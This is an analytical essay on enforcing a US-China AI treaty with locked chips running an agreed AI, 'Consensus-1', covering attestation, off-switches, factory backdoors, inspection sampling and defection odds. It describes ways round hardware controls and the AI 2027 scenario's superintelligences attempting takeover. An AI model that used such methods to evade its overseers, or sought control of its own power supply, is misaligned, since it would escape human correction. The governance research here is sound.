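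Google tried a similar design and gave it up, according to The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*, which cites a report in The Information based on unnamed sources. The first "Frozen" chip, an idea of Google's chief AI scientist Jeff Dean, would have contained the weights of Gemini, Google's main model. Google dropped it because each chip would have worked with only one version of Gemini and gone out of date too quickly. Its replacement, Frozen v2, builds part of the model's architecture (the plan of how its layers connect) into the chip but lets Google load new weights. Engineers project that it will produce 6 to 10 times more tokens per watt than Google's current chips, according to James (2026), *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*. Google plans to deploy it from 2028.

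Frozen v2 would do little for a treaty, because a government could load the weights of an AI with completely different goals, provided it had the same architecture. The earlier design couldn't run a different AI, which is what a treaty would need, but it failed commercially because this also kept it from running better ones.

### From a key in the chip to a report outside

A signature-checking chip depends on public-key cryptography, which uses pairs of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since.

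Suppose America and China have agreed on the weights of Consensus-1. They compute and jointly sign a hash of the file, a short number that identifies the file because nobody can feasibly find another with the same hash. Meanwhile, the factory builds the matching public key into every chip, in circuits that no later command can rewrite.

When the chip starts, it runs a small program from permanent memory. This program checks the signature on the next program before handing over control, and so on down the chain. The last program computes the hash of the weights as they load and compares it with the signed hash. If any check fails, the chip stops. The chip must also block changes to the weights after the check, or the owner could load Consensus-1, pass the check and then overwrite it.

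This is harder with a large AI because its weights are spread over many chips. Each chip has access only to its own part, so an owner might run genuine parts in an unapproved arrangement. The two countries would therefore have to sign both the parts and the plan for connecting them.

All these checks take place inside the owner's datacenter, where the rival can't watch. Attestation is meant to solve this. The rival sends the chip a random number. The chip combines it with the hash of the software it is running and signs the result with a private key that never leaves the chip. The rival checks the signature against a list of keys that the factory recorded when it made the chips. The random number is new each time, so the owner can't reuse an old report.

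The start-up check needs only a public key, so the owner gains nothing by reading the key and would have to alter the circuits to get around the check. Attestation, however, needs a secret stored inside a machine that the owner controls. If the owner extracts that secret, an ordinary computer can use it to sign false reports that a chip is running Consensus-1. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated commercial attestation.

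Neither mechanism evaluates the AI itself. A signature shows that the parties approved the file, but the weights could still contain a backdoor. If the treaty allows only Consensus-1, the chip just has to compare two numbers. But if it allows any "treaty-compliant" AI, someone has to examine each candidate and decide whether it complies before signing it, and the treaty depends on those decisions being right.

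### FlexHEG and embedded off-switches

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is the nearest thing to a complete design for a treaty chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes it as a substitute for the trusted third party that international agreements usually lack. A sealed enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a small auxiliary processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the auxiliary processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block it.

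If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a response that erases the secrets on both processors and ruins the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. The auxiliary processor follows rules written in software, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A rule that only the signed weights of Consensus-1 may run would also be written in software, and would be simpler than most such rules.

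Changing the rules requires signatures from a quorum, meaning at least *k* of *n* authorized parties. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive regular updates, perhaps every three months. To prevent the updates from being used to impose ever harsher rules, they would let any chip return to a basic set of rules that the parties have permanently approved. The design would be open source, and the auxiliary processor would send nothing out without the owner's knowledge. A chip could operate without any outside network connection.

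Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), describes a lock that is harder to remove. The lock consists of thousands of small "security blocks" scattered through the chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or routing data. Each block generates a random number and sends it to an outside authorizer. The authorizer signs the number and returns the signature as a license, and the block then adds to its usage allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

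To defeat Petrie's design, an attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, whereas in most computer security one successful attack is enough. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Some blocks could use different kinds of cryptography, or none, so that one mathematical breakthrough wouldn't unlock the whole chip.

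This kind of off-switch controls whether a chip runs but doesn't control what it runs. It could still enforce the treaty if the authorizer renewed a chip's license only after attestation showed that the chip was running Consensus-1. But attestation again depends on a secret inside the chip. Petrie also had weaker opponents in mind than a treaty between superintelligences would face, mainly a non-state group running a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious case.

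As of late 2026, the parts of a locked chip exist separately. Taalas has built a hardwired chip, and chips on sale today can check signed software and attest to their identity. The embedded off-switch exists only as a design. Petrie and colleagues described a FlexHEG prototype that was under way in August 2024. It was made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit and was not meant to meet all their security requirements. They were confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible but unsure how secure it could be, and they expected the research to take several years.

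If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, cites an estimate of four years for producing new chips that others can securely monitor. It suggests that modifying old chips could take one to two years if governments already know where they are. In AI 2027, the factories start converting about a month after the deal, presumably because superintelligences do the engineering. That would make present-day estimates a poor guide to how long the design work takes, but a better guide to how long it takes to build things.

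### Corrections, keys and the power switch

If Consensus-1 had a flaw, the owners of hardwired chips would have to manufacture corrected chips and replace every chip again. Taalas's two months covers only the first new cards. During the replacement, some machines would run the old version and some the new, and the two might give different answers about what the treaty requires. With signature-checking chips, the parties could sign a corrected file and install it everywhere within days. But whoever can sign a correction can also replace Consensus-1 with a completely different AI.

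That makes the choice of key holders as important as the text of the treaty. Suppose America and its allies hold *m* keys, China and its allies hold *m*, and neutral countries hold *t*. Neither side will want the other to change the AI with only the neutrals' help, so the quorum must exceed *m* + *t*. But if one side then refuses to sign, the remaining *m* + *t* keys are too few, so any rule that protects a side from being outvoted also gives it a veto.

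If China or America vetoes an update, the AI just stays as it is, which is tolerable. But if each can also veto licenses, either country could shut down the other's datacenters by doing nothing. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips, but a political crisis could last longer. The treaty could avoid this problem by adopting FlexHEG's fallback, with the original Consensus-1 as the permanently approved version. The chips would then keep running it without any further agreement between the two governments.

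Consensus-1 could also hold the keys itself, which would let it correct its own mistakes, but nobody else could correct it. The parties could instead destroy the keys after the first signing, which would make a signature-checking chip as unchangeable as a hardwired one. But a private key is only a number, so neither side could prove that it hadn't kept a copy. Hardwired chips have no key to steal, but anyone who controls the factory can produce chips with a different AI built in.

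With either kind of chip, the owner can still cut the power. This removes the penalty, because a datacenter without power can't be used against the government that owns it, but it doesn't break the commitment, since a chip without power isn't running a forbidden AI. Petrie's security blocks make a shutdown harder to reverse, because their allowance returns to zero when the power goes off and the owner would need a new license to restart the chips.

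Cutting the power would be a poor way for most governments to cheat. Unless the country had undeclared chips, it would lose the use of its own AI while its rival kept Consensus-1. Government control of the electricity still weakens the enforcement that AI 2027 describes, but letting Consensus-1 control its own power supply may remove the last way to stop it if it doesn't do what its designers intended.

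### What tamper evidence provides

AI 2027 claims only that its chips are tamper-evident, not that they are tamper-proof, meaning that nobody could tamper with them. The weaker claim is more believable because an owner has unlimited time to attack the chips and can practice on as many as it is willing to ruin. Petrie and colleagues call their enclosure tamper-proof, but "tamper-responsive" is more accurate because the enclosure detects an attack and destroys the chip before the attacker can use it.

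FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, has similar gradations. Level 2 requires physical evidence of tampering, and the higher levels add hardware that erases its keys in response to tampering. Nvidia's H100 passed at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia through the process. The validation covers how the chip protects its cryptographic functions, not any restriction on which AIs its owner can run.

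Tamper evidence helps only if someone looks at it in time. If inspectors visit each datacenter once a month, a government that tampers with its chips right after a visit has a month before anyone notices, which is about how long Agent-4 takes to build Agent-5 in AI 2027. Attestation could shorten the delay to minutes if the keys in the chips are still secret.

The treaty could treat a chip that stops reporting as a violation, but chips also break. If a country has a million chips and 5% fail each year, about 137 stop reporting on an average day. A government could claim that 10,000 stolen chips had failed. It could spread the claims over 73 days to match the expected rate exactly, or hide them among real failures over a longer period. The inspectors would therefore have to collect the broken chips and count them.

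AI 2027's argument for enforcement requires tampering to be discovered while enough converted chips are still intact to make punishment possible, but it doesn't require every chip to resist tampering. A method that takes an hour per chip and leaves a visible mark each time would probably be too slow to threaten the treaty. Unlocking a whole datacenter at once would be much more dangerous, even if inspectors could see the damage afterward.

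### Trusting the factory

An owner who can't defeat a lock after manufacture might have the factory build in a way around it. A few hundred extra transistors could make a chip skip the signature check when it receives a certain 128-bit number. Testing wouldn't reveal this, because a tester would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ numbers. The manufacturer could also hide a circuit that copies the owner's data or disables the chip during a war.

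These two fears conflict when the parties decide who should make the chips. If China makes its own, America will suspect that the lock can be bypassed. If America makes China's chips, China will suspect an extra off-switch. Assigning the finished chips by lottery would help against some tricks, because a factory that weakened certain chips couldn't know which side would receive them. It wouldn't help if every chip contained a secret circuit that only one side knew how to trigger. That side could use the circuit to unlock its own chips and disable its rival's.

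Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their layers to look for unauthorized changes. If a share *p* of the chips is bad and inspectors examine *n* of them, chosen at random from a large stock, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of the chips are bad, each chip has a 99% chance of being good. The chance that 100 chips are all good is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the inspectors have a 63% chance of finding a bad one. The number they need grows quickly as bad chips become rarer:

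| Share of bad chips | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 29 | 44 |
| **1%** | 299 | 459 |
| **0.1%** | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| **0.01%** | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, inspectors have to destroy a sample of roughly 3/*p* chips, where *p* is the fraction that are bad. If a country has a million chips, the 10,000 that Petrie worries about are 1% of them, and inspectors would have to destroy 299. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, this would cost about $9 million, which is trivial for a treaty of this importance. If the country has ten million chips, 10,000 bad ones are 0.1%, and the sample rises to 2,995. Both samples are about 0.03% of the country's chips. If only 100 chips were bad, inspectors would have to destroy about 3%.

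The calculation assumes that the inspectors recognize every bad chip they examine. If they recognize only a tenth of them, examining 299 chips gives them a 26% chance of finding one instead of 95%. Some changes are hard to see even in a good photograph, because altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors can change what a circuit does without moving any wires. If a flaw is in every chip, the inspectors need to examine only one, but they have to find a few hundred unexplained transistors among tens of billions.

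They also have to choose the sample themselves, after the factory has delivered the chips, or the factory will offer them good ones. Testing destroys a chip, so they can never test the ones that stay in service. They must keep watch over those chips so that nobody swaps them on the way to the datacenter.

Hardwired chips may be easier to check. Inspectors could read the weights from the metal layers of a sampled chip and compare them with the agreed design. The weights don't have to be secret from either side, because both helped to create Consensus-1. With a signature-checking chip, the inspectors can concentrate on the lock, which is far smaller than the rest of the chip. One of Petrie's security blocks is simple enough for a mathematical proof that it works as intended. But the inspectors would also have to show that no path through the other circuits bypasses the blocks.

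### Distrust of foreign chips today

The two countries already disagree about what American chips may contain. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia answered in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The company argued that a secret backdoor is always a dangerous vulnerability, because hackers could find it too.

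FlexHEG avoids part of this objection, since the mechanism would be open for both countries to study. But Nvidia's point about hackers still applies, because a lock that can stop every AI chip in a country is an obvious target. An attacker who stole enough keys, or destroyed all of them, could do enormous damage.

The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers ship them there through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one way to catch them. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 4 milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometers away. The method has worked in demonstrations with H100s, but like attestation, it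 depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone who extracted the key could copy it to a small computer near the server and ship the chip anywhere.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that a prohibited user has them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. The bill would also direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

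By November, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defense act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to keep it in the final version. The bill was then close to becoming law, but Congress still had to pass the defense act, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland describes the bill as requiring a mechanism for tracking locations or monitoring inventory, not an off-switch.

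Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require many cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will add physical inspections. World Journal's Chinese-language article *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports that the software runs on the customer's servers and that the chips have no built-in GPS or remote off-switch.

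These measures serve only the United States. An American company makes the chips and the tracking software, and American officials audit the results. China has no say in the design of either and has good reason to suspect that they do more than the US government admits. A treaty chip would restrict its owner far more than a tracker does, and both governments would have to accept it in their own military datacenters. China would be very unlikely to agree to that unless it helped design the lock, held some of the keys and could send its own inspectors into the factory.

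## Replacing the chips in stages

After America and China agree on a locked chip, they still have to remove the old chips. In *AI 2027* this takes months, and meanwhile each country runs locked chips that are bound by the treaty alongside old ones that its government or its AI still controls.

The treaty is most vulnerable while the chips are being replaced in stages. Before the replacement begins, each side deters the other with its full strength, and once it ends, neither has much left to attack with except any chips it has hidden. During the replacement, both sides are giving up strength that they can't easily regain, and each would prefer the other to go first. A government that plans to break the treaty also has a reason to do it early, while it still controls most of its chips.

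The *AI 2027* note described earlier argues that the swap protects itself, because a side that defects partway through has to fight its own locked chips as well as its rival. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't estimate the defector's chances, but a simple model gives a rough estimate.

### A model of defection during the swap

Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power. The converted share, f, is the fraction of a side's computing power that already runs on locked chips. (The earlier formula for surprise attacks used f for something else.) Suppose also that locked chips always fight whoever breaks the treaty, and that a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the computing power in the fight.

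A side that defects at f = 0.3 has 70 units left. It faces its own 30 locked units and its rival's 100, so its chance is 70/200, or 35%. In general, the chance is

(1 − f)/2.

At f = 0 this is 50%, the same as in a war without a treaty, and at f = 0.6 it is 20%. Under these assumptions, the swap never makes an attack more attractive. The rival's converted share doesn't appear in the formula, because its old and locked chips are both used against the defector. Even if one side replaced all its chips before the other replaced any, the other's chance would still be only 50%.

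But the two sides in *AI 2027* aren't equal. *AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has five times as much as DeepCent. If the stronger side has 500 units and the weaker side 100, their chances are 5(1 − f)/6 and (1 − f)/6 respectively.

| Defector's converted share (f) | Equal sides | Side with a fivefold advantage | Side with a fifth of its rival's computing power |
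|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 83% | 17% |
| **0.3** | 35% | 58% | 12% |
| **0.6** | 20% | 33% | 7% |
| **0.9** | 5% | 8% | 2% |

With 30% of its chips locked, the figure in the *AI 2027* note, the stronger side would still win more often than not. Its chance of winning would fall to 50% only when 40% of its chips were locked.

Until then, the treaty's terms have to keep the stronger side from defecting. Suppose, as in the earlier bargaining examples, that the winner of a war takes the whole prize and the war destroys a fifth of it. Defecting at f = 0.3 is worth 0.8 × 58%, or 47% of the prize, so the stronger side should keep any treaty that gives it more than that. At the start of the swap, it needs 67%. Under an even split, it would be tempted to attack at any point before a quarter of its chips were locked.

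A split in proportion to power, like the one Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 choose, gives the stronger side 83%, which is more than it could expect from fighting at any stage. The weaker side gets 17%, which is more than the 13% it could expect from fighting at the start. So both would keep this deal from the first day, even without locked chips. They would still want the locks, because without them the stronger side's lead could grow until it was almost certain to win and a war would do little damage.

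### If the locked chips stand idle

Consensus-1 might not fight. It could have a flaw, fail to recognize a breach, or control no weapons. Its designers might also have built it only to refuse to take part in an attack. The locked chips would then not help either side fight.

If both sides have converted the same share, the defector's chance is the same as before the swap: 50% if the sides are equal and 83% if the defector has a fivefold advantage. The treaty therefore neither deters defection nor creates a new danger.

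An uneven pace gives the slower side an advantage. If one side has converted 30% of its chips and the other 50%, the slower side has 70 units to fight with and the faster side has 50, so the slower side wins 58% of the time. If one side replaced all its chips before the other began, it would have nothing left to defend itself with. Keeping pace therefore matters most if the treaty AI fails to enforce the treaty. *AI 2027* has both countries finish together, which is a sensible precaution even if enforcement is expected to work.

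Partial enforcement would help a lot. Suppose Consensus-1 fights with a fraction e of the locked chips' strength. The slower side's 70 units then face 30e units at home and 50 + 50e abroad, so its chance is 70/(120 + 80e). At e = 0.25 this is 50%, so Consensus-1 could make up for a gap of 20 percentage points by using a quarter of its strength. The same gap is harder to make up early in the swap, when fewer chips are locked. If one side had replaced 10% of its chips and the other 30%, Consensus-1 would need half its strength.

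### What else could help a defector

A government that cut the power to its own locked chips just before attacking would have to fight only its rival. With 30% of each side's chips locked (f = 0.3), this would raise the attacker's chance of winning from 35% to 41% if the sides were equal, and from 58% to 78% if it had a fivefold advantage. With that advantage, it would remain the favorite until 80% of its chips were locked. If governments keep control of the power switch, the "supermajority" of locked chips in *AI 2027* would therefore have to be at least 80% of the stronger side's chips.

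A surprise attack would be most effective at the start of the swap. Suppose it destroys a fraction k of the rival's computing power before the rival can respond. With equal sides, the attacker's chance is (1 − f)/(2 − k). If k is 0.3, that is 59% at the start of the swap and 41% at f = 0.3. The chance falls below 50% once f exceeds k/2 (here 15%), or k if the attacker also cuts the power to its locked chips. Both countries would therefore want to get through the first part of the swap quickly. They could store the first locked chips until they had enough for a large step, then install them together.

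Factories can undo the swap if they keep making old chips. Suppose each side replaces 5 unlocked units with locked ones every month, but one side also builds 5 new unlocked units a month. After a year, that side has 60 locked units and still has 100 unlocked ones. Its chance of winning is 38%, instead of the 20% it would be without the new units. Inspectors who counted only replacements would report that it was on schedule.

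If both countries make only locked chips, growth in their computing power raises the share that is locked. A country that doubled its computing power this way would reach f = 0.5 without removing any old chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on another part of the draft treaty mentioned earlier, points out that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many more. The main risk it identifies is that a country will join the treaty, build up its chip industry and then withdraw, so it recommends stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips.

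The weakest part of the model is probably its assumption that computing power translates directly into military force. Suppose a fifth of a country's chips run its armed forces and provide four fifths of its fighting strength. If it replaces its civilian chips first, it loses only 7.5% of that strength by f = 0.3, and its chance of beating an equal rival is 46%. If it replaces the military chips first, its chance is 9%. *AI 2027* suggests starting with the most important chips, but a government that wanted to stay able to fight would start with the least important ones. The treaty would have to specify the order of replacement as well as the percentages.

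Some weapons barely depend on datacenters. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of much military technology but can't get into any country's nuclear command systems. Locked chips might not stop officers from launching missiles either. But this also works against a defector, because a country under attack could retaliate no matter how many chips that country had lost.

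A larger force may also win more often than its share of computing power. If the odds depended on the squares of the two sides' computing power, a defector at f = 0.3 would win 22% of the time against an equal rival and 66% of the time with a fivefold advantage. The proportional model gives 35% and 58%, so it may overstate the danger between equals and understate the danger from a much stronger side.

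### Why irreversible steps have to be gradual

Economists have studied gradual cooperation between rivals who have no treaty AI to punish a defector. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) analyzes two players who choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. Cooperating makes a player worse off and benefits the other. One of the paper's examples is disarmament, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild once destroyed.

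Irreversibility prevents either player from taking back a concession, but it also removes the usual punishment for cheating. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can respond to a defection by defecting too. Here, a player can only refuse to make further concessions.

The players can't disarm completely in one step, because a player that held back would get the full benefit of its rival's disarmament, and the rival would have nothing left to withhold. Each step needs the prospect of another one after it, so the process never quite finishes. Lockwood and Thomas think Thomas Schelling may have been the first to make the basic point, in 1960.

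The treaty game from the beginning fits their simplest case. In that game, keeping the treaty costs a side 1 point and gives its rival 2. Suppose each side can now carry out part of its obligations, with costs and benefits in proportion. Let δ be the value of a point in the next period compared with a point now. If δ is above 1/2, the most that both sides can have carried out after t periods is

1 − (1/(2δ))ᵗ.

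With δ = 0.9, they can complete 44% of the replacement in the first period, 69% by the end of the second and 83% by the end of the third. With δ = 0.6, those figures fall to 17%, 31% and 42%. If δ is 1/2 or less, they can't cooperate at all, because the prospect of later steps doesn't make up for what they give up in the first.

In this case the two sides can get as close to full cooperation as they like. When payoffs change smoothly, Lockwood and Thomas prove that cooperation stays below some level short of the ideal, although the gap shrinks as the players become more patient. In one of their examples, the ideal level is 1, but players with a discount factor of δ = 0.8 start at 0.4 and never get past 0.8. Near the ideal, one more joint step brings almost no net gain, while a player that skips it still avoids a real loss.

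This theory most closely fits a swap in which the locked chips stand idle, because a destroyed weapon can't be used against its former owner. It suggests that such a swap would slow down and might stall with both countries keeping some of their old chips. The theory may even understate the risk of war, because it assumes that the game goes on forever. A side that expected to win outright wouldn't care what its rival withheld afterward.

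In *AI 2027*, by contrast, every new locked chip makes defection less attractive, so the last steps should be the easiest. Some theories of trade agreements work the same way. Chisik (1998) models countries that lower their tariffs gradually while their industries specialize and invest in trading with each other. Those investments raise the cost of a later trade war, so cooperation starts slowly but keeps improving. The locked chips are a similar investment, except that they are also supposed to attack anyone who abandons the treaty.

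### How the destruction of chemical weapons ran late

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on April 29, 1997, used a timetable of irreversible steps. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. For the most dangerous category of weapons, which includes sarin and VX, the treaty text in the OPCW's *A. Declarations* required each country to destroy 1% of its stockpile within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of it within ten. One stated aim was "undiminished security during the destruction period".

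Equal percentages serve that aim because they preserve the ratio between unequal stockpiles. Russia declared about 40,000 tons and the United States about 28,000, so if both had kept to the schedule, Russia would always have had about 1.4 times as much. The treaty also defines destruction as an essentially irreversible process. A chip treaty would need a similar definition, since a government could reconnect old chips it had only stored.

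The steps grow from 1% to 19%, 25% and finally 55%, whereas the first step is the largest in Lockwood and Thomas's theory. The slow start gave countries time to build and test their destruction plants, and the treaty mentions the need to gain experience and build confidence. A slow start would suit a chip swap badly. If the swap took ten months and followed the same proportions, a defector with an equal rival would still have a 49.5% chance after three months and a 40% chance after five.

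Russia missed the first deadline. *CWC Conference Meets, Extends Deadline for Russia* (Brugger, 2000) reports that the members then merged the 1% target with the 20% target due in 2002. Russia later asked for more time to meet the 20% and 45% targets, and the main objections came from the United States and its allies. NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, reported at one point that Russia had destroyed 1.25% of its most dangerous weapons and the United States over 25%. By then the United States also needed an extension, and NTI expected Russia to support the request.

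This pace was much less even than *AI 2027* allows for, and it raised Russia's share of the two countries' remaining chemical weapons from about 59% to 65%. If the same thing happened in a chip swap between equal sides, and the locked chips stood idle, the slower side would have a 57% chance of winning a war.

The treaty allowed one extension of the final deadline, to 15 years at most. The members gave Russia and the United States the full extension, to April 29, 2012. A law journal article, *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), reports that by the end of 2011 Russia had completed 60% of its destruction and the United States 90%. Both missed the new deadline. Russia finished in 2017, ten years after the original deadline. OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States destroyed its last declared munition on July 7, 2023, more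 than 16 years after the original deadline.

The other members could have treated the delays as violations and imposed sanctions. In December 2011 they chose a softer response, which the law journal article calls an informal noncompliance procedure. They used a general power to make decisions under the treaty and avoided its provision on sanctions. Iran objected that the decision didn't recognize the delays as noncompliance, refer them to the United Nations or set a firm limit on how long the destruction could take.

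The treaty probably survived because the delays didn't look like preparations for an attack. Both countries blamed technical complications and environmental concerns, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and inspectors could see how much each had left. Since both were late, neither could easily denounce the other. Rich countries also helped Russia catch up. In 2002 G8 leaders pledged to raise up to $20 billion over ten years to secure and destroy weapons of mass destruction, including chemical ones. Most importantly, keeping more chemical weapons for a few extra years didn't give either country a realistic chance of defeating a nuclear power.

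A chip treaty could copy some of this. For example, the faster side might lend the slower one factories or engineers rather than choose between waiting and exposing itself. But the treaty couldn't allow as much delay. If AIs can make years of research progress in a few weeks, a country that replaced its chips a month late might gain enough of a lead to win. Consensus-1 would have to decide quickly whether the country had a broken production line or was preparing to attack, and a mistake could start a war with a government that had meant to comply.

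### A year with most of the chips switched off

In *AI 2027*, locked chips are a significant minority within three months of the deal. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* revises this timetable. Its AIs estimate that making enough locked chips will take nearly a year, because the robot factories that might speed up production don't exist yet. The treaty takes effect at the start of 2028, the first locked chips appear by spring, and Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips by the end of the year.

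Until the locked chips arrive, the countries rely on cruder measures that inspectors can check by eye. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. In the datacenters that stay open, they cut the high-speed cables between chips so that nobody can train a new AI. Inspectors from several countries remain on site. Later, the countries fit large datacenters with "server verifiers", devices that let auditors confirm that no training is taking place, and restore the connections.

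Only 13% of the computing power had been serving outside customers, so the countries can shut down most of the rest without cutting off all the users. Companies still have to ration access and withdraw their most expensive models, and the economy is in disarray. Some people discuss leaving the treaty, but the AIs persuade them to stay.

Lockwood and Thomas's theory helps explain why countries might accept such an abrupt shutdown when they wouldn't accept an equally abrupt swap. After a shutdown, if one side cheats, the other can turn its chips back on. In the theory, players who can reverse their cooperation and are patient enough can cooperate fully from the start, because each can punish the other by withdrawing that cooperation.

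But a cheater can also reverse the shutdown. Suppose two equal sides each have 10 units running and 90 switched off. If one secretly turns everything on, it has 100 units against 10, which gives it a 91% chance of winning until its rival does the same. The arrangement's safety depends on how soon inspectors notice and how long a restart takes. Cutting the cables helps, because a government would have to replace them before it could train a new AI. Hidden chips also matter more after the shutdown. The scenario's governments hope to keep them below 5% of all AI computing power, but 5% is half as much as they leave running legally.

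The scenario's author, named only as Steven, writes in a note that the deal could plausibly have collapsed, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have tried to take over and a world war would have followed. He had it hold largely because that was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo comments that the rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty seems to him "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he has often seen similar things happen in tabletop exercises. Steven notes that the emergency measures work only because people had invested in them before the crisis.

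## How arms-control treaties between states are verified

In *AI 2027*, monitors follow what the scenario calls standard protocols, and the two superintelligences design Consensus-1 under the motto "trust, but verify". President Ronald Reagan was fond of this motto, and the On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out American inspections, described it as the concept behind the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

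Treaties between the superpowers at first relied on national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that each side operates for itself. Data exchanges and inspections came later, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The United States had been proposing inspections for more than 30 years, but few agreements included them. One that did was the Stockholm Document of 1986, under which the United States carried out a single inspection in 1987. The INF Treaty gave the two superpowers the right to more than 340 inspections in its first full year, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019), an official history.

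### The INF Treaty, step by step

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987) banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It took effect on June 1, 1988, and gave both countries three years to destroy the missiles. The treaty and its protocols set out the procedure in detail.

Each side first declared what it had and where. The Soviet Union listed 826 missiles in the longer-range of the two classes, 470 of them deployed. The United States listed 689 and corrected this to 695 before the treaty took effect, so even a country with nothing to hide can miscount. Both sides updated their figures every six months. The longer-range missiles could be only in declared areas, at declared support sites or in transit, and no journey could last more than 25 days. Inspectors could therefore prove a violation by finding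 one missile anywhere else, without accounting for all of them.

Baseline inspections then checked the declarations. Within a 60-day period, American teams of up to ten people could visit 130 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams could visit 31 American ones. A team announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead but didn't name the site until it had been in the country for at least four hours. The host then had one hour to stop all treaty-limited equipment from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. One hour is too short to move many missiles unnoticed, but it would be long enough to copy an AI out of a datacenter. An AI with 671 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 671 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in nine minutes.

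The inspectors also watched the destruction. For some launchers, the protocol required workers to cut the launching mechanism in two and remove at least 0.85 meters of the vehicle behind its rear axle with a saw. Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by firing them, but it couldn't collect flight data except for safety, so that the launches wouldn't also serve as weapons tests. Representatives of both countries confirmed the results in writing.

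The fourth measure was permanent monitoring at one factory on each side. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, but one of its stages resembled a stage of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 American inspectors could live there and watch the gate around the clock, while up to 30 Soviet inspectors did the same at a former Pershing II rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Every vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to pass through a single gate with one road and one railway line. Inspectors could weigh and measure these vehicles, make images of the missiles inside their canisters, and look into eight canisters a year. They ignored anything too small to hold a missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides argued over CargoScan, the American imaging machine, until they agreed on technical changes that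 met Soviet concerns.

After the baseline inspections, each side could make surprise visits, 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10, for a total of 185 over 13 years. If the Soviets had cheated at one of 130 sites and the Americans had chosen 20 at random, the Americans would have had only a 15% chance of visiting that site that year. If the Soviets had spread a secret force over ten of the sites, the chance of a visit to at least one would have been about 82%. Surprise visits therefore worked best against cheating spread over many sites, which would have mattered most.

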